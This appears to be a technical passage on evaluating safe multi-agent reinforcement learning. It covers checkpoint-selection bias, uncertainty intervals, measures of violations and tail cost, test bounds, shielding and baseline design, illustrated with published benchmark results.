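The highest of several random scores tends to be above their mean, and the gap grows with the number of scores and their spread. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for 3 draws, 1.54 for 10, and 2.51 for 100.

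Suppose algorithms A and B both have a mean score of 2, but the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

| Number of tests | Expected maximum of A | Expected maximum of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

Judged by their maximums after 100 tests, B appears almost two tasks better than A, although their averages are identical. Even if A's mean rose by one task to 4, its expected maximum would be only 5.3, and B would still look better.

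Testing more often also raises the maximum. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested every 100 steps for 100,000 steps, so a maximum over one of their runs would have been the highest of 1,000 scores, but they avoided the issue by not reporting one. With 1,000 independent tests, B's expected maximum would be about 8.5. Liu and colleagues tested every 1,000 steps, which would give about 100 tests over the same training length. Comparing maximums from these two schedules would favour the algorithm tested more often.

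Real scores don't follow this calculation exactly. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so 100 tests contain less independent variation than 100 separate draws, and a team can't score above 10. The bias is still in the same direction.

Using maximum reward has misled researchers in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines a benchmark in which an algorithm gets the equivalent of two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 Atari games. One algorithm, CURL, appeared to be better than an older one, DER, but CURL was scored with a protocol that involved a maximum, while DER was scored at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues trained each algorithm 100 times and scored both in the same way, they found strong evidence that DER was better. Scoring DER with CURL's protocol also gave results far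 above those published for CURL.

### When reporting the best checkpoint is legitimate

A good argument for using the maximum reward is that a user needs only one good policy, which doesn't have to be the last one. If a team performs well at step 60,000 and badly at step 100,000, the user can deploy the checkpoint saved at step 60,000. An average over training would penalise the algorithm for policies that nobody would deploy.

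Researchers have debated the same question about optimisation algorithms. Birattari and Dorigo (2007) accepted running a randomised algorithm many times and keeping the best result, but they objected to using that result as a measure of the algorithm, because another researcher can't reproduce it. The objection applies to a single lucky result. A researcher can still measure the whole procedure of training ten teams and keeping the best by repeating it several times and averaging the results, with each batch of ten teams counting as one sample.

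A high score during training is weak evidence that a good policy was reachable, because it may be partly luck, as in the pole-balancing experiments. Suppose the checkpoints' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and luck in the test episodes adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The recorded scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the best of 100 will be about 3.5 points above the mean. Half of the variance is luck, so on average half of this lead disappears in a new test, and the checkpoint's true score is only about 1.8 points above the mean.

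Longer tests help find better checkpoints. With ten times as many episodes per test, the variance of the error falls from 1 to 0.1, and the true score of the selected checkpoint rises to about 2.4 points above the mean. The recorded score is still slightly too high, at about 2.6.

A fresh test removes this bias, and Gorsane and colleagues include one in the protocol they recommend for cooperative teams. The protocol tests the team on 32 episodes every 10,000 steps. At the end, it takes the best joint policy from training and runs it for 320 more episodes. They call the result the absolute performance, a metric they adopt from earlier work.

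The extra test makes a large difference. For example, a team trained for 2 million steps, the protocol's default for algorithms that reuse old experience, goes through 200 tests of 32 episodes. If its true win rate stays at 50% throughout training, each measured win rate has a standard error of 8.8 percentage points, and the highest of the 200 will be about 74% by chance. In the extra test of 320 new episodes, the same team will win about 50%, with a standard error of 2.8 points.

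The rule for choosing a safety-constrained team's checkpoint has to include cost, and the natural rule is to pick the checkpoint with the highest reward among those that meet the cost limit. Luck affects this rule as well. If a checkpoint has an expected cost of 11, the limit is 10 and the test has a standard error of 2, the measured cost will be within the limit 31% of the time. With five such checkpoints and independent tests, there is an 84% chance that at least one appears to meet the limit. The new test therefore has to measure cost again as well as reward.

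The selection should also apply to whole teams, since combining each agent's individually best checkpoint would create a new, untested joint policy.

Comparing selected checkpoints also requires every algorithm to have the same number of candidate checkpoints and the same number of selection episodes. Otherwise, an algorithm with more candidates has more chances to produce a good one.

### Summarising several training runs

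Retesting one checkpoint gives a reliable score for one team. To describe the algorithm, the researcher still has to combine the scores of several training runs, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote". The obvious summary is the mean, which is a good choice if the user cares about the expected result of one new run. But one extreme run can dominate it. Take eight runs with the scores

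$$-10, \; 0, \; 4, \; 4, \; 6, \; 8, \; 8, \; 8.$$

The mean is 3.5, though six of the eight runs scored higher. The median is 5, halfway between the two middle scores. The median would still be 5 if the two worst runs had both scored −10, or both 4.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. Here it is the average of 4, 4, 6 and 8, or 5.5. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean, and it uses more of the data than the median, so it varies less from one experiment to the next. In their Atari study, reliably detecting a 10% improvement took about 100 runs with the median and far fewer with the interquartile mean.

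However, the interquartile mean is a poor measure of safety because it discards the worst quarter of runs, which may be the ones that produced dangerous teams. It suits comparisons of typical reward, but anyone relying on a new training run needs to know about the −10 result.

A performance profile keeps the bad runs visible by plotting the share of runs that scored above each possible score $\tau$. In the example, 75% of runs scored above 0 and 50% scored above 5. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it alongside the interquartile mean. They also suggest reporting the probability that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task. They found that this probability was only 50–70% for many published claims of improvement on a set of procedurally generated games.

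### How uncertain the summary is

A different set of training runs would give a different summary score, so researchers should publish an interval with the score. The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate one. With ten runs, the researcher draws ten scores at random from the ten results, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean or interquartile mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the calculated values forms the interval. When there are several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs separately within each task, a method called the stratified bootstrap.

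A stratified bootstrap holds the tasks fixed. If each layout is treated as a task, the interval includes the uncertainty from training but not from the choice of layouts. Researchers making claims about all the layouts from a generator should resample the layouts as well.

The method works badly with three runs, the number that both shelter studies used per map. The chance of drawing the lowest score all three times is $1/27 \approx 3.7\%$, and the same is true of the highest score. Both chances exceed the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the bootstrap interval for the mean stretches from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores come from a symmetric distribution, all three fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

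Agarwal and colleagues also found that intervals from three runs were too narrow in their data. They needed 20 to 30 runs for a reliable bootstrap interval on a single Atari game, but only 5 to 10 runs per game when they combined all 26 games.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the bootstrap by default, but suggests checking whether the scores are regular enough to use an interval based on Student's t-distribution, because that interval needs less data. If the scores have standard deviation $s$ across runs, the t-based interval extends $2.48s$ either side of the mean with three runs, $1.24s$ with five and $0.72s$ with ten. The interval is wide with three runs because so few runs establish little.

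Comparing many algorithms on many tasks also raises the chance of a false positive. Liu and colleagues compared MHLRS with three other algorithms in six conditions, which makes 18 comparisons. If there were no real differences and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 60%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting for this, for example by using stricter intervals. MHLRS leads by so much on the tasks without the shelter rule that a correction would probably not change the conclusion. Three runs per map are too few to be confident about smaller differences, such as the one between FALCON and I-LPOPL on the adversarial maps.

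### What researchers report

The full learning curve, with an interval at each checkpoint, shows most of what the maximum and average leave out, including how quickly the team learned, whether it later got worse, and how well it performed at the end. Toro Icarte and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both published curves, but the tables in Liu and colleagues' paper contain only the maximum and average.

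Later protocols are more explicit about which policy the score describes:

| Study | Training runs | Policy scored | Test episodes | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2018 | 3 per map | Every tested checkpoint | Not stated | Curve with percentiles |
| Gorsane and colleagues, 2022 | 10 | Best checkpoint, tested again | 320 | Interquartile mean, 95% interval |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 3 per map | Highest score and all tests | Not stated | Maximum and average |
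| Tomilin and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | Final policy | 128 | Mean, 95% interval |

Gorsane and colleagues designed their protocol after surveying 75 papers on cooperative learning from 2016 to 2022. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many left out how often the researchers had tested the teams or on how many episodes. The protocol sets defaults for both. But it also rescales each task's scores so that the worst result among the algorithms is 0 and the best is 1. Adding a very bad algorithm to the comparison can therefore raise the other algorithms' scores, so readers also need the original returns.

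Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide a recent example from single-agent safe learning in *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks that runs on graphics processors. They trained each baseline algorithm with 20 seeds on eight tasks, measured how the 95% interval narrowed as they added seeds, and then chose to use ten. On average, the interval was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, after which it narrowed only slowly. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so similar results from three seeds can be misleading.

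Ten runs used to require a lot of computation for tasks like these, but that is becoming a weaker reason to do fewer. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one graphics processor, while an equivalent set in Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. They leave teams of agents to future work, and the time savings may be smaller there because more agents usually require more computation.

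Tomilin and colleagues score the final policy, but they also report a version of the average over training, which they call reward efficiency:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{R^{*}\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} R(t)\, dt.$$

Here $R(t)$ is the reward in a test after $t$ steps, training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, and $R^{*}$ is the best final reward that any of the compared safe algorithms achieved on the task. Dividing by $R^{*}$ makes tasks with different reward scales comparable. The algorithms ranked differently by efficiency than by final reward. Both measures are reasonable, so a researcher should choose the main one before seeing the results.

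## Measuring safety separately from reward

Liu and colleagues report that MHLRS earned an average reward of 0.51 on random layouts and 0.35 on adversarial ones with the shelter rule in force. If each score is a plain sum of +1s and −1s over the ten tasks, the team completed about 5.3 tasks on the random layouts and 5.2 on the adversarial ones. But a task scores −1 if the team fails to finish it or if an agent is outside the shelter at night, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

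The violation rate on the random layouts could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 47% of tasks. At 0%, the agents always reach the shelter in time but are too slow to finish the other 4.7 tasks, while at 47% they get caught outside in every task they fail. The score is 0.51 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a team that needs a better route planner from one that is unsafe.

Comparing this score with the one from the experiment without the rule doesn't settle the question. On the random layouts, MHLRS completed about 6.9 tasks without the rule and about 1.6 fewer with it. The drop could have happened because agents spent time in the shelter or because they didn't go there. Comparing algorithms doesn't help either, because FALCON completed fewer tasks than MHLRS under the rule (about 4.6) but could still have broken the rule less often. Recording the reason for each −1 would have answered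 these questions.

### Four measures

For each test episode, a tester can record whether the team completed the task ($G = 1$ if it did), whether it broke the rule at any step ($V = 1$ if it did), and the total cost $C$. Over $n$ episodes, these give four measures:

$$\text{task success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum G, \qquad \text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum V,$$

$$\text{mean cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum C, \qquad \text{safe success} = \frac{1}{n}\sum G\,(1 - V).$$

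The tester compares the mean cost with the cost limit. The safe success rate is the share of episodes in which the team completes the task without a violation, which is usually the outcome the robots' owner wants.

Testers have to count safe successes directly, because the safe success rate can't be calculated from the task success rate $s$ and the violation rate $v$ alone. It can be anywhere from $\max(0, s - v)$ to $\min(s, 1 - v)$. With 60% task success and violations in 40% of episodes, the safe success rate is 20% if every violation happens in an episode that succeeds, and 60% if they all happen in episodes that fail.

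All four measures are worth reporting. Task success shows when a team stays safe by never moving. A low safe success rate can mean that a team is reckless or that it is slow, so readers need the other rates to interpret it.

### Robots pushing a load past obstacles

Zheng and colleagues report three of these rates for SafeDiSTL, their training method for teams that share one safety constraint. SafeDiSTL tries to identify which robot most influenced a violation. It adds cost only when a violation gets deeper than any earlier one in the episode. If a load intrudes into an obstacle's safety margin by 0, 2, 1 and 5 cm in successive steps, the costs are 0, 2, 0 and 3, which add up to the deepest intrusion. SafeDiSTL then divides each cost among the robots based on how much a small change in each robot's action at that step would have changed the safety margin for the whole episode.

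In the main test, three robots push a heavy package to a goal past one, two or three round obstacles. Zheng and colleagues trained each algorithm six times and tested every team from the same 500 starts for each number of obstacles. Sharing the starts is good practice because no algorithm can do better just by drawing easier ones. However, the simulator creates the starts by rotating, mirroring and slightly shifting only eight layouts, so the test provides little evidence about other arrangements of obstacles.

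The comparison includes MAPPO, which ignores costs, and Gu and colleagues' two constrained algorithms. These are the averages over the six training runs:

| Obstacles | Algorithm | Reached the goal | No violation | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 1 | MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
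| 3 | MAPPO | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 | MACPO | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |

With one obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided violations three times as often as MAPPO, but its safe success rate was slightly lower. In most of its safe episodes, the package never arrived, and only about a fifth of its successes were safe, compared with 84% for SafeDiSTL. A reader who saw only how often MAPPO-Lagrangian and MAPPO avoided violations would probably expect MAPPO-Lagrangian to have far more safe successes.

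With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL still had the highest safe success rate, even though it broke the rule more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian. But the difference of 1.3 percentage points is too small to rank the two algorithms. Their safe success rates had standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.0 points across the six runs, so the difference has a standard error of about 1.0 point. The 28.6-point lead with one obstacle is much more convincing because its standard error is about 4.2 points.

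A simpler version of SafeDiSTL split the cost equally among the robots. In episodes with one obstacle, it avoided violations 74.4% of the time but reached the goal only 0.5% of the time. It would look far better than MAPPO-Lagrangian if only their violation rates were compared.

Safe success rates also depend on how a violation is defined. In the main text, Zheng and colleagues describe a safe success as one where the package never touches an obstacle. The constraint in their appendix also requires a clearance of 2 cm, so some recorded violations may be near misses. A smaller margin could raise every algorithm's safe success rate without any change in behaviour.

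### When reward looks almost the same

In Zheng and colleagues' second test, four robots travel through two gaps to a shared destination while staying close enough to relay messages to each other. MAPPO had the highest average return, 130.4 against 125.1 for SafeDiSTL, but its robots almost always lost contact. Its safe success rate was 0.8%, compared with 43.9% for SafeDiSTL.

Zheng and colleagues also report a "safe return", which replaces the return with zero in any episode that has a violation. SafeDiSTL averaged 75.3 on this measure, and MAPPO averaged 1.5. Safe return is useful when some successes are better than others, but it works only if a return of zero is bad. If a robot gets −1 for every step until it arrives, all its returns are negative, so replacing the return with zero in episodes with violations would reward those violations.

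In this test, "safe" means only that no link in the shortest network joining the robots exceeds 3.325 m, slightly less than their radio range of 3.5 m. The rule doesn't cover collisions, so a robot can bump into an obstacle in an episode that counts as a safe success.

The third test has no natural definition of success. Six agents control how fast traffic enters a city centre from the surrounding districts, and the centre must not hold more than about 8,786 vehicles. Zheng and colleagues therefore report the number of completed trips alongside the time spent above the limit, both relative to MAPPO:

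| Algorithm | Completed trips | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 100% | 100% |
| MACPO | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% | 0.9% |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% | 0.3% |

SafeDiSTL is the obvious choice if brief overloads are acceptable. If the centre must never be overloaded, MACPO's lower traffic flow may be worth accepting, because it is the only one of the four methods with no recorded violation. Choosing between them with a single combined score would require fixing how many trips an overload is worth.

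### Winning battles and losing units

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* introduces CA-MAMBA, an algorithm that learns a simulator of its environment, including the costs, and trains mostly inside that simulator. In one test, each agent controls a unit in a StarCraft battle, and the cost is the number of units the team loses. If the battle ends with enemies still alive, the team's surviving units usually count as lost too.

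One scenario gives the team nine units and a cost limit of 0, so it should win without losing any of them. These are the averages of three training runs:

| Algorithm | Interactions with the game | Battles won | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA | 100,000 | 82% | 4.23 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 100,000 | 0% | 9.00 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 96% | 2.22 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 5 million | 100% | 0.44 |

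CA-MAMBA learned much faster, but its cost was far above the limit. If each battle it didn't win had the full cost of 9, those battles account for 1.62 of the average cost and victories for the other 2.61. That is about 3.2 lost units per victory, so the team usually won by sacrificing about a third of its units.

MAPPO-Lagrangian did better than CA-MAMBA on both measures after 1 million interactions, ten times as many as CA-MAMBA used, but it still didn't meet the limit after 5 million. Its final cost of 0.44 could mean that it broke the rule in anywhere from about 5% of battles, if it lost all nine units whenever it lost any, to 44%, if it never lost more than one.

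At 100,000 interactions, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than MAPPO-Lagrangian in 23 of the 24 combinations of scenario and cost limit, and a higher win rate in 22. But it met none of the twelve limits of zero and only five of the twelve higher limits. A lower cost than the baseline therefore doesn't show that a method satisfies the constraint.

The cost in this test doesn't measure safety alone, because surviving units add to it when the team fails to win. The developers saw this in a battle between two groups of eight marines. When they put a large fixed penalty on cost, the agents learned to avoid combat, nearly every battle ran out of time, and the cost was at its maximum of 8, presumably with most of the marines alive. Counting survivors as cost removes the benefit of hiding, which is sensible in training. For testing, reporting units killed and battles not won separately would be more informative.

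### Two ways an average can hide harm

Suppose a team has a cost of 0 in 90 test episodes and 200 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 20, so it passes a limit of 25, as does a team with a cost of 20 in every episode. If 20 means a few scratches and 200 means a wrecked robot, the two teams shouldn't get the same safety rating.

The first team's pass is doubtful even on expected cost. Its cost per episode has a standard deviation of 60, so the mean of 100 episodes has a standard error of 6. An approximate 95% interval for the expected cost runs from 8 to 32, so the true value could easily be above 25. Testers need more episodes to check the mean when harm is concentrated in a few of them.

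Tail measures make the bad episodes visible. The simplest is the share of episodes with a cost above some serious level. If that level is 100, the share is 10% for the first team. Percentiles are also common, but one set slightly too low can miss the problem. The first team has a cost of 0 in 90% of its episodes, so its 90th percentile is 0 and its 91st is 200.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids this jump by averaging the worst share $\alpha$ of the episodes:

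$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{k=1}^{\alpha n} C_{(k)},$$

where $C_{(1)}$ is the highest cost, $C_{(2)}$ the second highest, and so on. For the first team, the average of the worst 10% is 200 and the average of the worst 20% is 100. For the second team, both are 20. The drawback is that few episodes contribute to the result. The worst 1% of 500 episodes is only five, so an estimate of it is very uncertain.

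A mean over training runs can mislead in the same way. In one of CA-MAMBA's experiments with the half-cheetah robot, the mean cost over three runs was 19.1, below the limit of 25, but one of them ended above the limit. In another, with a limit of 5, the mean was 29.1 although two of the three runs were within the limit. Reporting how many runs met the limit, as the paper does in most of these cases, is a simple way to avoid misreading the mean.

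An average over agents can hide harm too. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* defines the team's cost as the mean of the agents' costs. If seven of eight robots have a cost of 0 and the eighth has a cost of 40, the team's cost is 5, which is within a limit of 10. Adding eight idle robots with a cost of 0 would halve the team's cost to 2.5 without making anyone safer.

Per-agent costs reveal this, but the tester has to decide whether to average over episodes or take the maximum over agents first. Say one of the eight robots has a cost of 40 in every episode, but it is a different robot each time, chosen at random. Each robot's expected cost is 5, so

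$$\max_i \mathbb{E}[C_i] = 5, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i C_i\big] = 40.$$

The first number shows whether one robot regularly bears more harm than the others. The second shows how much harm the worst-affected robot bears in a typical episode. If the same robot had the cost of 40 in every episode, both numbers would be 40.

These measures work only if the environment records harm separately for each agent. In both of CA-MAMBA's benchmarks, every agent receives the same cost, and the paper notes that constraints on individual agents remain untested. In StarCraft, a tester could still log which units die and might find that the team always wins by sacrificing the same one.

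SafeDiSTL computes a separate cost for each robot, but that cost isn't a suitable measure of blame. It depends on how strongly the robot's action influenced the safety margin and ignores the direction of the influence. A robot that pushed the package away from the obstacle could therefore get a larger share of the cost than one that pushed it closer. The cost is meant for training, and Zheng and colleagues mention the missing direction as something to improve.

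### What a test with no violations establishes

If a team completes 100 test episodes without a violation, its violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. As with draws of layouts, if each episode has an independent probability $p$ of containing a violation, the probability that $n$ episodes contain none is $(1 - p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

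$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1 - p)$ is close to $-p$, so taking logarithms gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean episodes | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound means that if the true violation rate were above 3%, fewer than one test in twenty would show no violations. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 3%. If the test contains one violation, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, or 4.7% for 100 episodes.

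A 3% violation rate is high for a machine in regular use. A team that makes 50 deliveries a day would average 1.5 violations a day. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation, and a team is likely to pass that test only if its true rate is well below 0.1%. A team with a true rate of exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of passing, compared with 74% at a rate of 0.01%.

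The bound also limits the expected cost, but only if the cost of an episode has a known maximum. If no episode can cost more than 200, then 100 episodes with zero cost suggest an expected cost of at most $0.03 \times 200 = 6$. That is enough evidence for a limit of 25 but not for a limit of 5.

All of this assumes that the policy stays fixed throughout the test and that the tester chooses the number of episodes in advance. A tester who restarts the count after every violation will eventually get 100 episodes without a violation from almost any team. It also assumes that the test conditions match those in which the team will work and that the simulator detects every violation.

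Independence is the easiest assumption to break by accident. If 100 episodes come from only five layouts, and the layout determines whether a violation occurs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 45% rather than 3%.

Pooling episodes from several training runs causes a similar problem. Six teams with 500 clean episodes each provide 3,000 clean episodes, but they come from only six training runs. Even if none of the six teams is unsafe, up to 39% of future training runs could produce an unsafe team.

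### Violations during training

Researchers should also state which policies a safety measure covers. Zheng and colleagues measured their rates in tests after training, while the averages for MHLRS cover all of training. The StarCraft results come from training episodes, with no separate test. CA-MAMBA's figures average the episodes between 95,000 and 100,000 interactions, while those for MAPPO-Lagrangian cover up to 50,000 interactions.

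Costs from training episodes can be higher or lower than those of the finished policy. Agents usually act more randomly in training to discover better strategies, and some of their violations may disappear when they stop exploring. An average over a long window can also be too low, because it can include good episodes from before a policy got worse.

Harm during training matters in its own right when agents learn on real machines. One suitable measure is the total cost above the limit over all $K$ training episodes,

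$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0, \; C_k - d),$$

where $C_k$ is the cost of episode $k$ and $d$ is the limit. It is important to take the maximum before adding. With a limit of 25, an episode with a cost of 50 and one with a cost of 0 average exactly 25, but the first went 25 over the limit and the second can't undo the damage.

CA-MAMBA multiplies cost by a weight that rises when a training episode exceeds the cost limit and falls when one is below it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* proves that if this weight grows sublinearly with the number of updates, the long-run average cost meets the limit. The paper also notes that this result doesn't bound how many episodes exceed the limit.

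An algorithm that learns quickly may cause less harm in training simply because it needs fewer episodes. In the battle with eight marines on each side and a cost limit of 0, CA-MAMBA reached a cost of 2.05 per battle after 100,000 interactions. It fought about 3,000 battles in that time, each with a cost of at most 8, so its total cost was at most about 24,000. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost per battle was 8.00 after 100,000 interactions and still 5.67 after a million. If its battles were about as long and its cost never fell below 5.67 in between, its total cost over the million interactions was at least about 170,000.

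However, fast learning can also make training more dangerous. On the two-agent ant task, CA-MAMBA accumulated more cost above the limit than MACPO over the first million interactions, but MACPO's ant had barely learned to move by then. Evaluations therefore need to report training costs, like final costs, alongside the performance the algorithm reached.

### Shielding

Testing can make a high violation rate unlikely, but it can't rule out violations. A shield is meant to rule them out by blocking unsafe actions before the agents take them, or by replacing them with safe ones. Adalat and colleagues derive the shield from a finite model of the environment and a temporal logic formula. Their method is for formulas whose violation always shows up within a finite number of steps, such as "always, if it is night, be in the shelter", which one step outside at night breaks permanently.

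The shelter task illustrates how to build a shield. The designer first marks every state in which the agent is outside at night. The designer then marks any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark. The shield blocks any action that could lead from an unmarked state to a marked one.

Suppose there are five steps left before night and the shelter is three steps away. The agent can step away from the shelter, because it would then be four steps away with four steps left. If it is three steps away with three left, the shield allows only moves towards the shelter. If it is three steps away with two left, the state is marked, and no shield can get the agent to the shelter in time.

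The simplest shield for a team is a central one that sees every agent's intended action and blocks unsafe combinations. This requires communication at every step. Without communication, each agent needs its own list of allowed actions, and these lists can be too restrictive. In Adalat and colleagues' two-agent game, only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe, but separate lists allow only (0, 0).

One solution is to let agents rely on guarantees about each other's behavior, called contracts. If agent 2's shield makes it always play 0, agent 1 can safely play 1, and the team can reach the outcome with the higher reward. These guarantees may depend on each other, so the method verifies them all together. During training, the team learns which of the verified contracts yields the most reward.

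The shields guarantee that every sequence of joint actions they allow satisfies the formula in the model, however badly the agents have learned. This guarantee is much stronger than any test result, and it applies from the first episode of training, when a team without a shield would be most dangerous. By contrast, Tomashevskiy's safety layer for cars, which relies on forecasts, still allowed some collisions.

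The guarantee holds in a real environment only if the model includes everything that can happen there. The probabilities in the model don't have to be right, because a shield has to prevent every possible violation, however unlikely. It makes no difference whether a robot's wheels slip 1% or 5% of the time, but if the model leaves out slipping altogether, the shield may allow a move that ends in a collision.

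Covering every possibility can also make a shield impractically cautious. If moves in the grid sometimes fail, an agent that leaves the shelter might fail to move at every step until night. This is extremely unlikely but possible, so the shield would never let the agent leave. A designer would have to accept a small probability of violation or assume a limit on the number of failed moves.

Adalat and colleagues' model also assumes that each agent's policy has access to the complete state of the environment, so its guarantee doesn't cover sensor errors. The contracts require every agent to meet its obligations. If agent 2's shield crashes, or a person takes control of agent 2, agent 1 may no longer be safe.

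Testers should still count violations when a team is shielded, because even one means that the model, the formula or the code is wrong. They should also check that the formula matches what the designer intended, because a shield enforces a rule as written, even if the rule is bad.

Task success matters at least as much with a shield as without one, because blocking actions can prevent the team from finishing. A shield can also lower the reward if none of the available contracts allows the best safe behaviour. The tester should also record how often the shield blocks an action. If it does so constantly, the agents may not have learned to be safe on their own. Running the same policies in simulation with the shield turned off would show how much their safety depends on it.

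## Designing baselines and ablations

A safe success rate of 40% could be excellent on one task and poor on another. To judge it, a researcher needs baselines, which are results from other algorithms or policies on the same test. To find out which parts of a new algorithm matter, the researcher also needs ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component at a time.

### Which baselines a safety test needs

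An unconstrained baseline shows how much reward a team can earn by ignoring the safety rule, and how often it then breaks the rule. The baseline should be as similar as possible to the algorithm being tested. For example, Zheng and colleagues built SafeDiSTL on MAPPO, so MAPPO is a natural choice for measuring the effect of their safety method.

The unconstrained result can also help set the cost limit. In *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues set the limits for Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo at half the cost that standard algorithms had reached after 1 million training steps. A limit chosen this way usually forces a team to change its behaviour. But the limit depends on how well the standard algorithm had learned by then, because a robot that can barely move may have a low cost, which would make the limit very strict.

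The usual constrained baselines are MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which Gu and colleagues introduced together. Both update the agents one at a time, so each agent's update accounts for the changes to the agents before it. In MACPO, each update maximises the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If no such update exists, MACPO takes a recovery step to reduce the cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian instead favours actions with a high value of

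$$A_R - \lambda A_C,$$

where $A_R$ and $A_C$ estimate how much an action raises future reward and cost compared with the policy's average action. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Including both MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO as baselines is useful because they have different weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues found that MAPPO-Lagrangian was slow to meet the safety limit when controlling simulated robot hands, while MACPO's performance got worse when they divided control of an ant-like robot among six agents.

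A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty for cost from the reward. Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, object that such penalties conflict with the other rewards, so even the optimal policy may break the safety constraint. This is true if the penalty is too small, but a well-chosen penalty makes a strong baseline. Let $J_R$ and $J_C$ be a policy's expected reward and cost, and suppose $\pi$ maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$ for some fixed $\lambda \ge 0$. Any other policy $\pi'$ with no more cost than $\pi$ then satisfies

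$$J_R(\pi') \;\le\; J_R(\pi) + \lambda\big(J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi)\big) \;\le\; J_R(\pi).$$

So no policy can earn more reward than $\pi$ without a higher cost. A researcher can train teams with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the highest-reward team that meets the limit. If a constrained algorithm only matches this result, its main advantage is that it doesn't require a search for $\lambda$.

The last baseline is a simple safe policy written by hand. In a warehouse, each robot could follow its shortest route and stop whenever a robot with higher priority comes near. In the shelter task, an agent could work until it has just enough time left to reach the shelter. There is little reason to use a learned team that can't earn more reward than this baseline.

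In *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to explore an unknown area full of obstacles. A safety filter checks each move and replaces any infeasible one with the closest feasible alternative. They mention frontier-based exploration, a traditional method that sends the robot to the edge of the explored area, but their simulations compare only policies they trained themselves. Frontier-based exploration with the same filter would have been a good simple baseline, because any difference in coverage would then come from the choice of route.

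None of the baselines in the 2024 shelter study (FALCON, I-LPOPL and I-DQN-L) is a cost-constrained algorithm, and MHLRS has no separate cost either. The lead Liu and colleagues report for MHLRS is therefore over algorithms that weren't designed to meet a safety limit.

MAPPO-Lagrangian could be adapted to the shelter task. The environment would emit a cost of 1 the first time an agent is outside at night, so an undiscounted limit of 0.05 would allow violations in at most 5% of episodes. Each agent would also need to observe the time of day and the remaining steps of its task, and the other algorithms should receive the same information.

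### Equal settings and equal tuning

Liu and colleagues gave all four algorithms the same input features, actions, network architecture and optimiser, including a learning rate of 0.0005. This rules out some unfair advantages, but a setting that suits one algorithm can suit another poorly. Suppose a new algorithm completes 8 tasks with a learning rate of 0.0005 and 6 with 0.0001, while a baseline completes 5 and 9 at the same two rates. The new algorithm wins 8 to 5 if both use 0.0005, but the baseline wins 9 to 8 if each uses its better rate.

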